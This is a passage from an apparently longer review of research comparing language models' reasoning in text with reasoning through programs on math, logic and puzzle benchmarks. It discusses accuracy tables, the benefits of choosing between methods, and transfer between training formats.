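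*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares text and code directly. Li and colleagues altered every GSM8K test question in eight ways, such as changing the numbers, rephrasing the question, adding a step, adding an irrelevant fact or removing a necessary one. GPT-4 wrote the variations, and human annotators corrected about a fifth of them. The paper reports each model's relative drop, the share of its original accuracy that it loses on the altered questions.

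When the numbers in the problems changed, MAmmoTH-Coder, which writes programs, lost 11.8% of its accuracy, and Abel, which reasons in text, lost 14.0%. Both models have 13 billion parameters. Code's advantage here is small, and because Abel started slightly higher, both ended at about 57%. When the problems included irrelevant facts, text did better than code.

| Model | Form | GSM8K accuracy | Relative drop | Accuracy with irrelevant facts |
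|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | Text | 66.7 | 31.8 | 45.5 |
| MetaMath | Text | 70.8 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| MAmmoTH | Programs | 62.4 | 40.6 | 37.1 |
| SEGO | Programs | 72.5 | 43.9 | 40.7 |

SEGO had the highest score on the original questions but fell below both text models on the changed ones. One of MAmmoTH's errors shows how this can happen. Jack has 100 dollars, and Sophia gives him a fifth of her 100 dollars, then spends 30 dollars of the rest on a book. MAmmoTH's program puts every number in the question into a variable, subtracts 1/5 and 30 from 100, and prints 69.8, but Jack has 120 dollars.

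These models differ in their training data as well as in the form of their solutions, and MetaMath's relative drop is only 1.2 points smaller than MAmmoTH's. Comparing prompts on the same models is more informative. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B on 120 questions and their 960 variations, and the prompt that asked for programs did worst. Scoring may explain part of this, because when a question lacks a necessary fact, the model gets credit for a phrase such as "does not provide", which a program is unlikely to print.

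Changing the numbers can also affect formulation. In another GSM-Plus question, Paul has 80 marbles and loses a quarter of them. When the fraction was written as "1/4", SEGO's program correctly subtracted a quarter of the marbles. When it was written as "0.25", the program subtracted 0.25 marbles, leaving 79.75 instead of 60.

### A newer model on altered problems

The models tested on GSM-Plus are from 2023, and most of them make many mistakes on the original questions. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, each paired with the GSM8K question it was made from. The model reasoned in text, wrote a single program, or wrote code step by step, which is a form of interleaved reasoning. The last two columns count the problems that the model got right in the original version but wrong in the altered one, and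 the reverse.

| Method | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

Text lost 1.3 points and single programs lost 1.7, a difference of four problems in 1,000. Kutakh tested whether the three methods differ in how often answers change and got p = 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05. More than half of the test statistic comes from answers that changed from wrong to right, where code did better than text. The test therefore gives little support to Kutakh's suggestion that text is the most robust method.

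Individual problems are more revealing. In one of them, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". A program could easily go wrong like this:

```
cannoli = 40
corn = 2 * cannoli
cannoli = cannoli + 60
corn = corn + cannoli - 40
print(cannoli + corn)
```

The program prints 240. The question is more naturally read as comparing the corn with the 60 cannoli that Allan buys, so he buys 20 corn and the total is 200. But by the fourth line, `cannoli` holds all 100 in the house. The interpreter runs the code as written, including this misreading. On the altered versions of this problem, both code methods failed 9 times out of 11 and text failed twice.

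In another problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, he writes back the same amount, and each page takes him six minutes. He therefore writes 30 pages a week, which takes three hours. Step-by-step code gave six hours every time on the original question, apparently because it also counted the letters Mike receives. Text and single programs always got it right. Reading the result of each step didn't help the model find its error, since the code ran properly.

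The study's main weakness is that its 1,000 problems come from only 100 templates, about ten from each, and problems from the same template share the same original question. The cannoli template alone could account for nine of the 31 problems that single programs newly got wrong. Treating these repeats as independent exaggerates the evidence. Kutakh's test also doesn't account for all three methods answering the same problems, and this omission tends to hide real differences. The study covers one model, which may have seen GSM-Symbolic in training, and it doesn't separate the effect of new names from that of new numbers.

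Even so, the scores are what one would expect from a model that does school arithmetic reliably. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic are small, so running code corrects almost no arithmetic errors, while misreading a problem can spoil a solution in text or code. At least one of the remaining errors comes from a wrong reference answer. The question describes a flower bed 111 feet long, with plants 12 inches wide and 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants and must buy the rest at 6 dollars each. All three methods answered about 162 dollars, which is the cost if each plant takes up 2.5 feet. The reference answer, 342 dollars, allows only 1.5 feet per plant because it leaves out the width of the plants.

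## Which problems each method solves, and what choosing between them gains

Text and code can score almost the same while solving different questions, so choosing the better method for each question could beat using either one throughout. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, ChatGPT solved 80.8% of the questions in text and 79.2% in code. A perfect selector, which takes the right answer whenever either method finds it, would score 8.6 points higher than text alone.

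We can use these three numbers to sort the questions into four groups. At least one method solved 80.8 + 8.6 = 89.4% of the questions, so neither solved the other 10.6%. Code solved 79.2%, so text alone solved 89.4 − 79.2 = 10.2%. Text solved 80.8%, so code alone solved 89.4 − 80.8 = 8.6%. Both methods solved 80.8 − 10.2 = 70.6%.

| | Code right | Code wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text right | 70.6 | 10.2 | 80.8 |
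| Text wrong | 8.6 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| Total | 79.2 | 20.8 | 100 |

Exactly one method was right on 18.8% of the questions, or about 248 out of 1,319. The two methods still tended to fail on the same questions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on only about 4% of them (0.192 × 0.208).

Each method solves some questions that the other misses. By contrast, the results were nearly one-sided when Tong and colleagues ran each program and also had the model simulate it. Running the program gave the right answer and simulating it did not in 33.08% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.61%.

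### Text against a second run of text

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so some of the 18.8% may have little to do with the difference between text and code. To check, Zhao and colleagues paired ChatGPT's text solutions with a second set of text solutions to the same questions. The model always picked the most likely token for the first set, and used a temperature of 0.1 for the second, which makes the choice of tokens only slightly random.

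The second run also scored 80.8%. A perfect selector would add 7.5 points when choosing between the two text runs and 8.6 when choosing between text and code. Only one of the two text runs was right on 15% of the questions, split evenly between them. So most of the apparent difference between text and code is variation between samples. The remaining 1.1 points come to about 15 questions, and a gap of that size between two groups of roughly 100 questions could easily be chance.

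With GPT-4, Zhao and colleagues used a different control, a second text prompt with more complicated worked examples, which scored 95.1%. A perfect selector would gain 2.5 points by choosing between text and code, and 1.7 points by choosing between the two text prompts. These gains are not directly comparable because each is measured from the stronger method in its pair, which scored 94.6% for text and code and 95.1% for the two text prompts. The selector would reach 97.1% with text and code and 96.8% with the two text prompts, a difference of about four questions.

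| Model | Pair | Scores | Perfect selector | Right choices by the model | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Text and code | 80.8 and 79.2 | 89.4 | 60.4 | +1.8 |
| ChatGPT | Text and text again | 80.8 and 80.8 | 88.3 | 52.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and code | 94.6 and 94.0 | 97.1 | 72.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and text with harder examples | 94.6 and 95.1 | 96.8 | 58.8 | +0.1 |

The fifth column counts only the questions that exactly one of the two solutions got right.

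Zhao and colleagues did not pair two runs of code, so it isn't clear how much programs vary from one attempt to the next. They also ran text at a low temperature, and two text runs with the randomness that researchers normally use for voting would probably differ on more than 15% of the questions.

### Evidence that the two forms still differ

The two methods' wrong answers seem to have somewhat different causes. Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors by cause in the 50 questions that ChatGPT got right only in text and the 50 that it got right only in code. Text made more arithmetic errors and did worse at breaking a problem into parts, where variables helped programs keep track of how quantities relate. Code more often overlooked or misread something in the question, and it had more trouble with problems that require working backwards.

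Olivia's problem becomes one of these if she has 8 dollars left after buying the bagels and we have to find how much she started with. A program that follows the order of the story would subtract the cost from a starting amount that is still unknown. It is easier in prose to start from the 8 dollars left and add back the 15 she spent.

If these categories are right, code helps with one part of formulation and hurts with another, and the interpreter accounts only for the arithmetic. But Zhao and colleagues didn't apply the same categories to disagreements between two text runs. Many of the 100 questions are probably in the sample by chance, and a reader who knows which answer is wrong can usually find a cause for it.

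The model's ability to choose between two solutions is better evidence. When ChatGPT had to choose between a text solution and a program and only one was right, it chose correctly 60.4% of the time. Between two text solutions, it chose correctly 52.2% of the time, which is close to chance. For GPT-4, the figures are 72.6% and 58.8%. Some of the advantage of pairing text with code comes from text being right more often, since always choosing text would have been right 54.3% of the time for ChatGPT and 55.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than that, so it could often tell from the solutions which one was wrong, although the sample was small, at about 74 questions.

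The voting results support the same conclusion. ChatGPT's accuracy in text alone levelled off at about 88.2%, even with 80 samples. When the model solved each question in both text and code, chose between the solutions, and voted over the chosen answers, it reached 89.5% with 20 rounds, a gain of 1.3 points, or about 17 questions. If code only added random variation, extra text samples should have produced the same gain. The selection step could account for some of it, but selecting between two text runs had not improved accuracy.

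Mixing forms of reasoning was also much cheaper than taking more text samples. Five rounds of the combined method scored 88.2% for $29, while 80 text samples reached the same score for $180.

### Choosing after reading both solutions

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the model solves a question in text and in code. If the answers differ, the model gets the question and both solutions and picks a solution, guided by a few examples in which one solution contains a deliberate mistake. The larger models get the text solution's final answer but not the program's output, so they have to judge the program by reading it.

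Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the error rate of any such combination. Let R(*x*) be the probability that the weaker method solves question *x* minus the probability that the stronger one does. Let ρ(*x*) be the probability that the selector picks whichever method is better on that question. Then

error of the combination = error of the stronger method − average of |R(*x*)| × (ρ(*x*) − *n*(*x*))

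where *n*(*x*) is 1 if the stronger method is also better on question *x* and 0 otherwise. If the weaker method is better on a question, a good choice gains something. If the stronger method is better, the best that the selector can do is lose nothing. The size of R(*x*) matters because a choice between two methods that are equally likely to succeed changes nothing.

For one run of each method, R(*x*) is 1, −1 or 0, and the formula becomes simple arithmetic on the four groups. With ChatGPT, text is the stronger method, so

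gain = 8.6 × (share of code-only questions where the selector picks code) − 10.2 × (share of text-only questions where it picks code)

Compared with always using text, a perfect selector gains 8.6 points, while choosing by coin toss loses 0.8 points (4.3 gained minus 5.1 lost). To gain anything, a selector must choose correctly on more than 54.3% of the questions that only one method gets right, because always using text already gets 54.3% of them right.

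Zhao and colleagues also prove that a combination can beat both methods even if the selector picks the better one an arbitrarily small share of the time. Suppose that code always solves 5% of the questions, all of which text always fails, that text always solves another 5%, all of which code always fails, and that text is very slightly better on the other 90%. A selector that is right on the first two groups and wrong on the rest picks the better method only 10% of the time but gains almost 5 points over text alone. This doesn't make selection easier in practice. The success rates in the table already leave out the questions where the choice makes no difference, and the 54.3% threshold still applies to the rest.

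Selection raised ChatGPT's score by 1.8 points to 82.6%, about a fifth of the gain a perfect selector would give. It raised GPT-4's score by 1.0 point to 95.6%, and Codex's by 3.2 points over code, from 71.5% to 74.7%. ChatGPT's published figures are slightly inconsistent. Choosing correctly on 60.4% of the 18.8% of questions where the choice matters would give 70.6 + 11.4 = 82.0%, a gain of 1.2 points rather than 1.8. The same calculation for GPT-4 and Codex gives the scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

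The gains also depend on which solution comes first in the prompt. Codex picked the text solution 71.9% of the time when it came first and 17.3% when it came second. With text first, the combination scored 69.9%, worse than code alone. The main results use the better order for all three models. In the other order, ChatGPT's gain falls from 1.8 to 0.8 points and GPT-4's from 1.0 to 0.5.

Even in its better order, ChatGPT chose text 89.9% of the time, so it switched to code on only about 25 of the 248 questions where the choice mattered. Most of those switches must have been right for the score to rise.

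A stronger model is better at choosing between text and code solutions. Zhao and colleagues combined ChatGPT's text solutions with Codex's programs. With ChatGPT as the selector, accuracy rose 0.4 points above ChatGPT's text score. With GPT-4, which chose correctly 84.8% of the time, it rose 3.6 points to 84.4%. But GPT-4 solves 94.6% of the same questions by itself, so anyone with access to it would get more correct answers by having it solve the questions directly.

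### Choosing before solving

Solving every problem twice and comparing the solutions takes at least twice the work. It would take less work for a model to choose a method for each problem before solving it. *INC-Math* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, about 1,300 problems. The model could choose between text, a program, a program followed by reasoning in text about its result, and a plan in text followed by a program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

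| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50.6 | 18.3 |
| Program | 36.6 | 11.7 |
| Program, then text | 50.9 | 14.9 |
| Text, then program | 47.6 | 18.4 |
| The model picks one of the four | 51.4 | 16.7 |
| Majority vote of all four | 55.6 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o mini scored 0.8 points higher when it chose its method than when it always used text, a gain of about 11 problems. Its score was also 0.5 points higher than when it always wrote a program first and then reasoned in text. Llama did worse when it chose than when it always used text.

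Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini chose appropriately 82.5% of the time, but they count any choice as appropriate when none of the four methods would have worked. The other 17.5% are problems that the chosen method got wrong and another method got right, so perfect selection would have scored about 69%, compared with the model's 51.4%. Some of that gap is due to luck, as the GSM8K control showed, and four attempts at each problem leave more room for luck than two. The study did not include repeat runs, so it can't show how much of the gap is luck.

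The majority vote did better than the model's own choice, but it needs all four solutions. Much of its gain may also come from repeated attempts, since voting over 15 text samples raised ChatGPT's score on GSM8K by more than 6 points.

A problem's subject partly predicted which method would work. GPT-4o mini's text solutions beat its plain programs in all seven subjects, so choosing between those two by subject means always using text. A plan in text followed by a program did best in number theory (70.8%, compared with 63.0% for text) and in counting and probability (58.5%, compared with 52.9%). Text alone did best in precalculus. The model made little use of this pattern when it chose its own method, solving 64.3% of the number theory problems, barely more than with text.

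Combining text and code in one solution can also introduce errors. Compared with the program alone, a program followed by text fixed 272 wrong answers and made 80 right ones wrong. In one problem, the program gave the domain of √x/√(1 − x²) as SymPy's `Interval(0, 1)`, which wrongly includes x = 1, where the denominator is zero. The text step worked through the conditions and corrected this to [0, 1). But compared with text alone, a plan in text followed by a program fixed 158 wrong answers and made 189 right ones wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that the program often reuses a wrong intermediate result from the plan.

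Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, got a somewhat larger gain from a more elaborate way of choosing. Before solving a problem, the model gives itself ten ratings, such as how easily it can formalize the problem and how likely its code is to run properly. A small classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, uses the ratings to choose between text and code. Across 30 benchmarks, exactly one method was right on 24.8% of the problems, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash the classifier chose the right one 65.3% of the time. This raised the harmonic mean of the benchmark scores by 2.2 points. That mean gives the lowest scores the most weight, so the gain isn't comparable with gains on GSM8K.

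Stein and colleagues also found that much of what looks like code is actually text reasoning. When they simply asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for programs, more than half of the programs on algorithmic tasks had the answer written into them. For a question about a picture of colored objects, one program sets two counts to zero, reasons about the picture in its comments, resets the counts to 2 and 1 and outputs 3. The right answer is 1. The interpreter only adds two numbers that the model has already chosen. If many of the programs in a comparison are like this, the comparison is partly between two forms of text reasoning, which would make the overlap look larger than it is between text and programs that compute the answer.

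A developer can also train a model to choose between text and code. In *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models with access to code tend either to reason in text unless the prompt asks for a program or to use code in a fixed pattern. For each training problem, they sampled solutions with and without code, estimated how often each kind succeeded, and trained the model to favor the choice that had worked better. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 60.4% to 71.4% on 500 MATH problems. That 11-point gain can't all be credited to better choices, because the starting point was a base model reasoning in text and the training also rewarded correct solutions.

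### Puzzles where a program can be tested

Selection is much easier when the problem includes a way to detect wrong programs, as puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program that captures the rule must turn the first grid of every example pair into the second, and running the program in Python checks this.

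Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same synthetic puzzles. One learned to write a Python program for each puzzle's rule, and the other learned to output the new grid directly. On 400 test puzzles, programs solved 18.8% and direct answers 15.3%. Using a program if one fitted all the examples, and the direct answer otherwise, solved 26.5%. This gain of 7.7 points over programs alone is much larger than any selector achieved on GSM8K. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

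Li and colleagues trained many models to write programs and many to answer directly, using different random starting points. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, while models of different kinds did not, so the difference between the methods was not just random variation between training runs. Programs did better on puzzles that need exact computation or combine several concepts, and direct answers did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

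This doesn't settle the matter for text reasoning, because the model that answers directly writes no intermediate steps. Writing a program differs more from answering immediately than from working through a solution in prose. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that in the 2024 competition on these puzzles, the best entries using only programs or only direct answers scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined the two.

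A similar test with pictures does include text reasoning. A Bongard problem shows six images that follow a rule and six that don't, for example shapes with a horizontal neck and shapes with a vertical one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, told models the rule and asked them to classify two held-out images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 83.5% of the time in text and 82.1% with programs. It reached 86.5% when it used programs that had classified at least 90% of the other images correctly, and used text when there were none.

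Claude's programs did better than its text on problems about spatial relations (79.2% against 74.4%) and worse on problems about concepts (85.8% against 90.4%) and numbers (75.6% against 87.8%). GPT-4o's programs did worse than its text in every category, and combining the two added only 1.5 points. So whether text and code complement each other depends on how well the model programs, as it did for GPT-4o mini on MATH. Without repeat runs, it is hard to say how much of the difference between categories is due to chance.

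### 256 attempts at each problem

Giving each method many attempts also reduces the role of luck. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all of 256 independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵⁶. For *p* = 5%, that is about two in a million, and even for *p* = 1% it is only 8%. A model that fails all 256 attempts therefore almost certainly solves the problem very rarely, if at all, whereas a single failure is weak evidence of this.

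Lin and Xu ran this test on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They used two models based on Qwen3-8B, one that interleaved its reasoning with a Python interpreter and one that used only text. For 15.4% of the problems, the code model found a solution and the text model never did. For 1.8%, the reverse was true. Combined with the total scores, these percentages give the following counts.

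| | Code solved it | Code never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Text solved it | 341 | 9 |
| Text never solved it | 79 | 83 |

Here, code solved almost everything that text did and a good deal more. On GSM8K, by contrast, about a tenth of the questions were solved only by text and about a tenth only by code. The nine problems that only text solved here may be ones that both models solve very rarely.

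The lead for code persisted as the number of attempts grew, as these pass@k scores show.

| Attempts per problem | Text | Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 64.4 | 17.3 |
| 8 | 51.5 | 68.7 | 17.2 |
| 64 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 15.3 |
| 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 13.7 |

Text needed 256 attempts to reach a score that code reached with eight. Going from 128 to 256 attempts added 2.6 points to text's score, compared with 1.9 for code, so the gap would probably have narrowed further with more attempts. Text had therefore not reached a ceiling, contrary to Lin and Xu's conclusion that code breaks one.

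The code model's lead could come from its training, the interpreter or both. Lin and Xu trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 competition problems, going through them three times. They trained a text model the same way, but they label the text baseline in the 256-sample test as plain Qwen3-8B, which suggests that it had no such training.

Lin and Xu have a partial answer to this objection. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning raised a text model's score at one attempt but lowered it at many. If the same held here, the untrained baseline would be harder to beat at 256 attempts than a trained text model. But they didn't report this test for their own text model, and the objection remains strong for the scores at one attempt.

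The length limit is also a problem, because Lin and Xu capped each response at 16,384 tokens. A reasoning model working in text can easily need more than that for an olympiad problem, and an unfinished solution counts as wrong. Text may therefore be able to solve some of the 79 problems in a longer response, which is the situation Lin and Xu's theorem about token budgets describes. Running the text model again with a higher cap would show how many.

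### Gains on abstract problems

An interpreter should help most on problems that reduce to a known algorithm. To check this, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard computation could solve each problem, from 1 (too abstract for computation to solve) to 5 (a textbook exercise for an algorithm). Code's lead over text was largest on problems rated 4 or higher, but it still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on those rated 2.5 or lower.

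Lin and Xu explain this by how the model uses code. In one problem, the model has to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), each up to 100, for which a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* of another fits inside a circle. It reasons in words to turn the geometry into an equation, then writes a loop that checks all 10,000 pairs and counts 940. In another, it has to find the largest number λ for which a statement about the roots of two polynomials always holds. It guesses √3 from a simple case, uses Python to compute the roots for a few other cases, finds no counterexample, and then works out an algebraic argument for the guess.

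In both solutions, the model comes up with the key idea in text, and code makes the idea easy to carry out or test. Testing ideas with code could plausibly help on abstract problems, because a model that can check a guess in a few lines can try more guesses. It also makes formulation less separate from execution, since the results of a computation help the model decide what to do next.

The difference in training matters most for the 9-point lead on abstract problems. Even if an interpreter helped little there, a model trained on thousands of competition problems could beat one without this training. The ratings come from another language model, and Lin and Xu don't report how well they match human judgment. So the result makes it less likely that the interpreter helps only with calculation, but it doesn't establish that running code improves abstract reasoning.

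Bai, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different training method. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason with an interpreter, and it beat several competing methods on five mathematics benchmarks. Using pass@k, they found that code extends the range of problems a model can solve, which they attribute to the interpreter's computing power. Lin and Xu put more weight on new ways of approaching a problem.

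Bai and colleagues also found that solutions with code were shorter than long solutions in text. This supports the suspicion that a length cap favors code in such comparisons.

### Which programs a model can learn from

The problems a model can solve in code depend on the programs it has learned to write. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, studied how complex the programs in the training data should be. They had ChatGPT write more than 60,000 new word problems with Python solutions, and scored each solution's complexity by multiplying a structural score by a logical one.

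The structural part depends on the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its pieces fit together, and combines the tree's size, its depth and the variety of its parts. The logical part multiplies two older measures from software engineering and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. One of them, difficulty, is

(distinct operators ÷ 2) × (total operands ÷ distinct operands)

The other, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the program. The program for Olivia's bagels has four distinct operators, counting `print`, and uses eight distinct operands 13 times in total. Its difficulty is 2 × 13/8 = 3.25, and it has only one path. A loop with a condition inside it has three paths, which would triple the product for a program of the same difficulty.

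Bi and colleagues trained versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion parameters on 1,700 examples of low, medium or high complexity. The low-complexity examples were mostly prose with very little program, and the high-complexity ones had many conditions and nested functions. Medium complexity worked best on all four sets of word problems, but complexity made little difference with the largest models.

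This describes when programs are good training material, a narrower question than when code beats text. The four test sets are school word problems, which rarely need complicated programs, so more complex examples might have worked better on harder problems.

Bi and colleagues made one direct comparison with text. They took 1,700 examples of medium complexity, rewrote the solutions in words, and trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on the code and another on the text. The model trained on code was clearly better on all four test sets. As with PAL's original lead, the interpreter may explain the gain as much as the structure of code does. Bi and colleagues name both as likely reasons.

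## Training in one form and testing in the other

If text and code draw on one underlying skill, a model that trains on problems in one form should also get better at the other. If they are separate skills, it should improve only in the form it trained on.

The transfer to expect between text and code depends on which part of problem-solving the training exercises. Suppose a model learns from programs for problems like Olivia's bagels. It practices turning the story into `money - bagels * price`, but the interpreter does the arithmetic. The model may get better at formulating problems, which would help it in words too, but it gets no practice at subtracting 15 from 4718203. A model that learns to work out the output of programs someone else has written practices carrying out the steps, but not formulating the problem.

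| Training material | Practice in formulation | Practice in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions in text | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that the model writes and an interpreter runs | Yes | No |
| Given programs whose output the model works out | No | Yes |

Researchers call both of the last two "training on code", so their results can seem to conflict when they measure different things.

### One planning problem in three forms

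*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its main task is planning. In one problem, someone is buying headphones. Searching for available headphones takes 15 minutes, reading reviews 15, watching a video review 10, adding the headphones to the cart 1 and entering the card details 3. Reading the reviews and watching the video can overlap, but both must start after the search and finish before the headphones go in the cart. The shortest possible time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which is 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes.

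They wrote every problem in three ways.

- Text: the steps, times and ordering rules in plain English, with a question about the shortest possible time.
- Graph: a list showing which numbered step leads to which, with the times, and a request for the longest path from start to end.
- Code: a Python function that finds the longest path, an input for it, and a request for its output. The model has no interpreter, so this is code simulation.

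Lin and colleagues trained each model on 1,364 problems in one form, then tested it on 225 problems in all three. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them in four ways: on correct answers alone, on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, on the model's own correct solutions, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format.

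Training helped in the form the model practiced, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other forms. Models trained on graphs or code generally did not improve on text. Even when a gain carried over, accuracy stayed well below what the model reached in the form it had practiced. Reinforcement learning gave the highest scores in the practiced form but lost much of its advantage when the form changed. Larger models transferred no better than small ones.

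These results probably reflect how the problem is formulated more than a difference between text and code. To solve the text version, the model must see that the answer is the longest chain. The graph version states that the task is to find the longest path, and the code version supplies the whole algorithm. A model that trains on the graph or code version therefore practices carrying out a procedure but never has to recognize when to use it. The models' mistakes fit this explanation. For example, after training on graphs, the smallest Qwen model added up all five times in the headphones problem and answered 44 minutes.

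Lin and colleagues show that practicing execution does not teach a model to formulate problems. They did not test whether learning to write programs improves a model's reasoning in text, which is the more important question for program-aided reasoning.

### Graphs first, then text

Training on graphs did help with text when training on text came afterwards. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on graphs and text in different orders. They measured training in steps, where each step is one update of the model's parameters.

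| Training | Accuracy on text problems (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on text | 78.2 |
| 80 steps on text | 69.8 |
| 40 steps on text | 53.8 |
| 40 steps on text, then 40 on graphs | 43.1 |
| 40 steps on code, then 40 on text | 38.2 |
| 40 steps on graphs and text mixed together | 38.2 |

The model that started with graphs scored 8.4 points higher than the one that spent all 80 steps on text, solving about 19 more of the 225 problems. It also matched the much larger GPT-4o, which had no extra training. Its solutions suggest that it learned from the graphs to compare every chain of steps, which is part of carrying out the procedure. In a problem about mowing a lawn, the model trained only on text followed one chain and answered 75 minutes, while the model that started with graphs compared two chains and correctly answered 85. It could use this habit in text once it had learned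 which problems needed it.

Starting with code made results worse, apparently because the model had learned little from it. After 40 steps it solved only 33.8% of the code problems. Training on graphs first also helped with code. A model trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on code solved 78.7% of the code problems, compared with 37.3% after 80 steps on code alone. It therefore seems best to start with a form that the model learns quickly, whether or not it looks like a program.

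The benefit depends on the model and the training method. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the same order raised accuracy on text only from 61.3% to 63.1%, a gain of four problems. With ordinary fine-tuning on answers instead of reinforcement learning, the order made almost no difference (24.9% compared with 24.4%).

Lin and colleagues explain successful transfer as analogy, in which a model solves a new problem by mapping it onto a closely matching one it has already learned. For a model trained on graphs and then text, success on a problem had a correlation of 0.265 with how close its best matches were and 0.245 with how many similar problems the model had learned. Both correlations are weak and nearly equal, so they only weakly support the explanation.

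### The same test on mathematics

Lin and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on hard MATH problems and on university physics problems, each in text and in a parallel Python version. They don't report the model's scores before training, but the models trained on physics can serve as a rough baseline for math. The table shows accuracy on 200 math problems after 20 training steps.

| Trained on | Math in text (%) | Math in Python (%) |
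|---|---|---|
| Math in text | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Math in Python | 24.0 | 58.5 |
| Physics in text | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Physics in Python | 31.0 | 41.5 |

Training on math in Python produced no visible gain on math in text, where the model scored no better than the models trained on physics. Training on math in text may have helped with math in Python, where the model scored 48.5%, higher than both physics-trained models. One of those leads is only 7 points, though, which could be chance with 200 problems.

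A model trained first in Python and then in text scored 43.5% on math problems solved in text, compared with 38.5% after 40 steps of training in text alone. But the score with text-only training was 40.5% after 20 steps and fell two points over the next 20. The five-point lead is not much larger than that fluctuation.

### Formal languages that a machine runs

In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues had models write their own solutions, which makes the study a better test of formulation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on logic problems with solutions in one of four formats, then tested it in all four. One format was ordinary text, and outside software ran the solutions written in the other three.

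- Python: a program that computes the answer step by step.
- Z3: a set of logical conditions for Z3, a theorem prover that checks whether they can all hold.
- Constraints: a list of unknowns, the values each can take and the rules they must obey, which a Python library searches for a solution.

Training on Python carried over well to text, Z3 and constraints. Training on constraints raised accuracy on constraints by 28.1 points and also helped in text, but it lowered accuracy by 15.8 points in Python and by 8.9 in Z3.

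Unlike Lin and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that training on programs helped models reason in text. This may be because the models practiced different things, since writing a program for a logic problem requires formulating the problem and working out a given function's output does not. The studies also used different tasks and models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

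Transfer from Python to the other two formal languages has a simpler explanation, because solutions in both are Python code that calls a special library. A model that learns to write valid Python has already learned part of what they need. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the large amount of code in the model's pretraining data may also contribute. The harm from constraints is harder to explain. They suspect that it comes from differences in structure between the languages. For example, a constraint solution only states what must be true, while an ordinary program has to say how to find the answer.

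Another experiment helps separate writing valid code from formulating the problem well. Jiang and colleagues added a mixture of formal-language solutions to the model's general training data, and recorded how many of its programs ran and how many gave the right answer. If programs that fail to run count as wrong, dividing the number of right answers by the number of programs that ran gives the accuracy of those that ran.

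| Format | Accuracy before → after (%) | Programs that ran (%) | Accuracy of those that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.7 → 52.7 | | |
| Python | 40.0 → 44.0 | 75.4 → 83.5 | 53.1 → 52.7 |
| Z3 | 27.1 → 34.8 | 68.2 → 76.5 | 39.7 → 45.5 |
| Constraints | 20.0 → 37.0 | 52.2 → 68.1 | 38.3 → 54.3 |

In Python, the whole gain came from the model writing more programs that ran. Those programs were correct no more often than before. With constraints, the model also wrote better solutions. The 3-point gain in text is the only figure here that bears on text reasoning. It is small, and the added data may have included some solutions in text.

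Shrestha and colleagues translate text solutions into Python and run them, a method that could show how much of such a gain comes from better formulation. After training on programs, a model should make fewer formulation errors in text but about as many execution errors as before. None of these training studies counts the two kinds of error separately.

### Programming data and text reasoning

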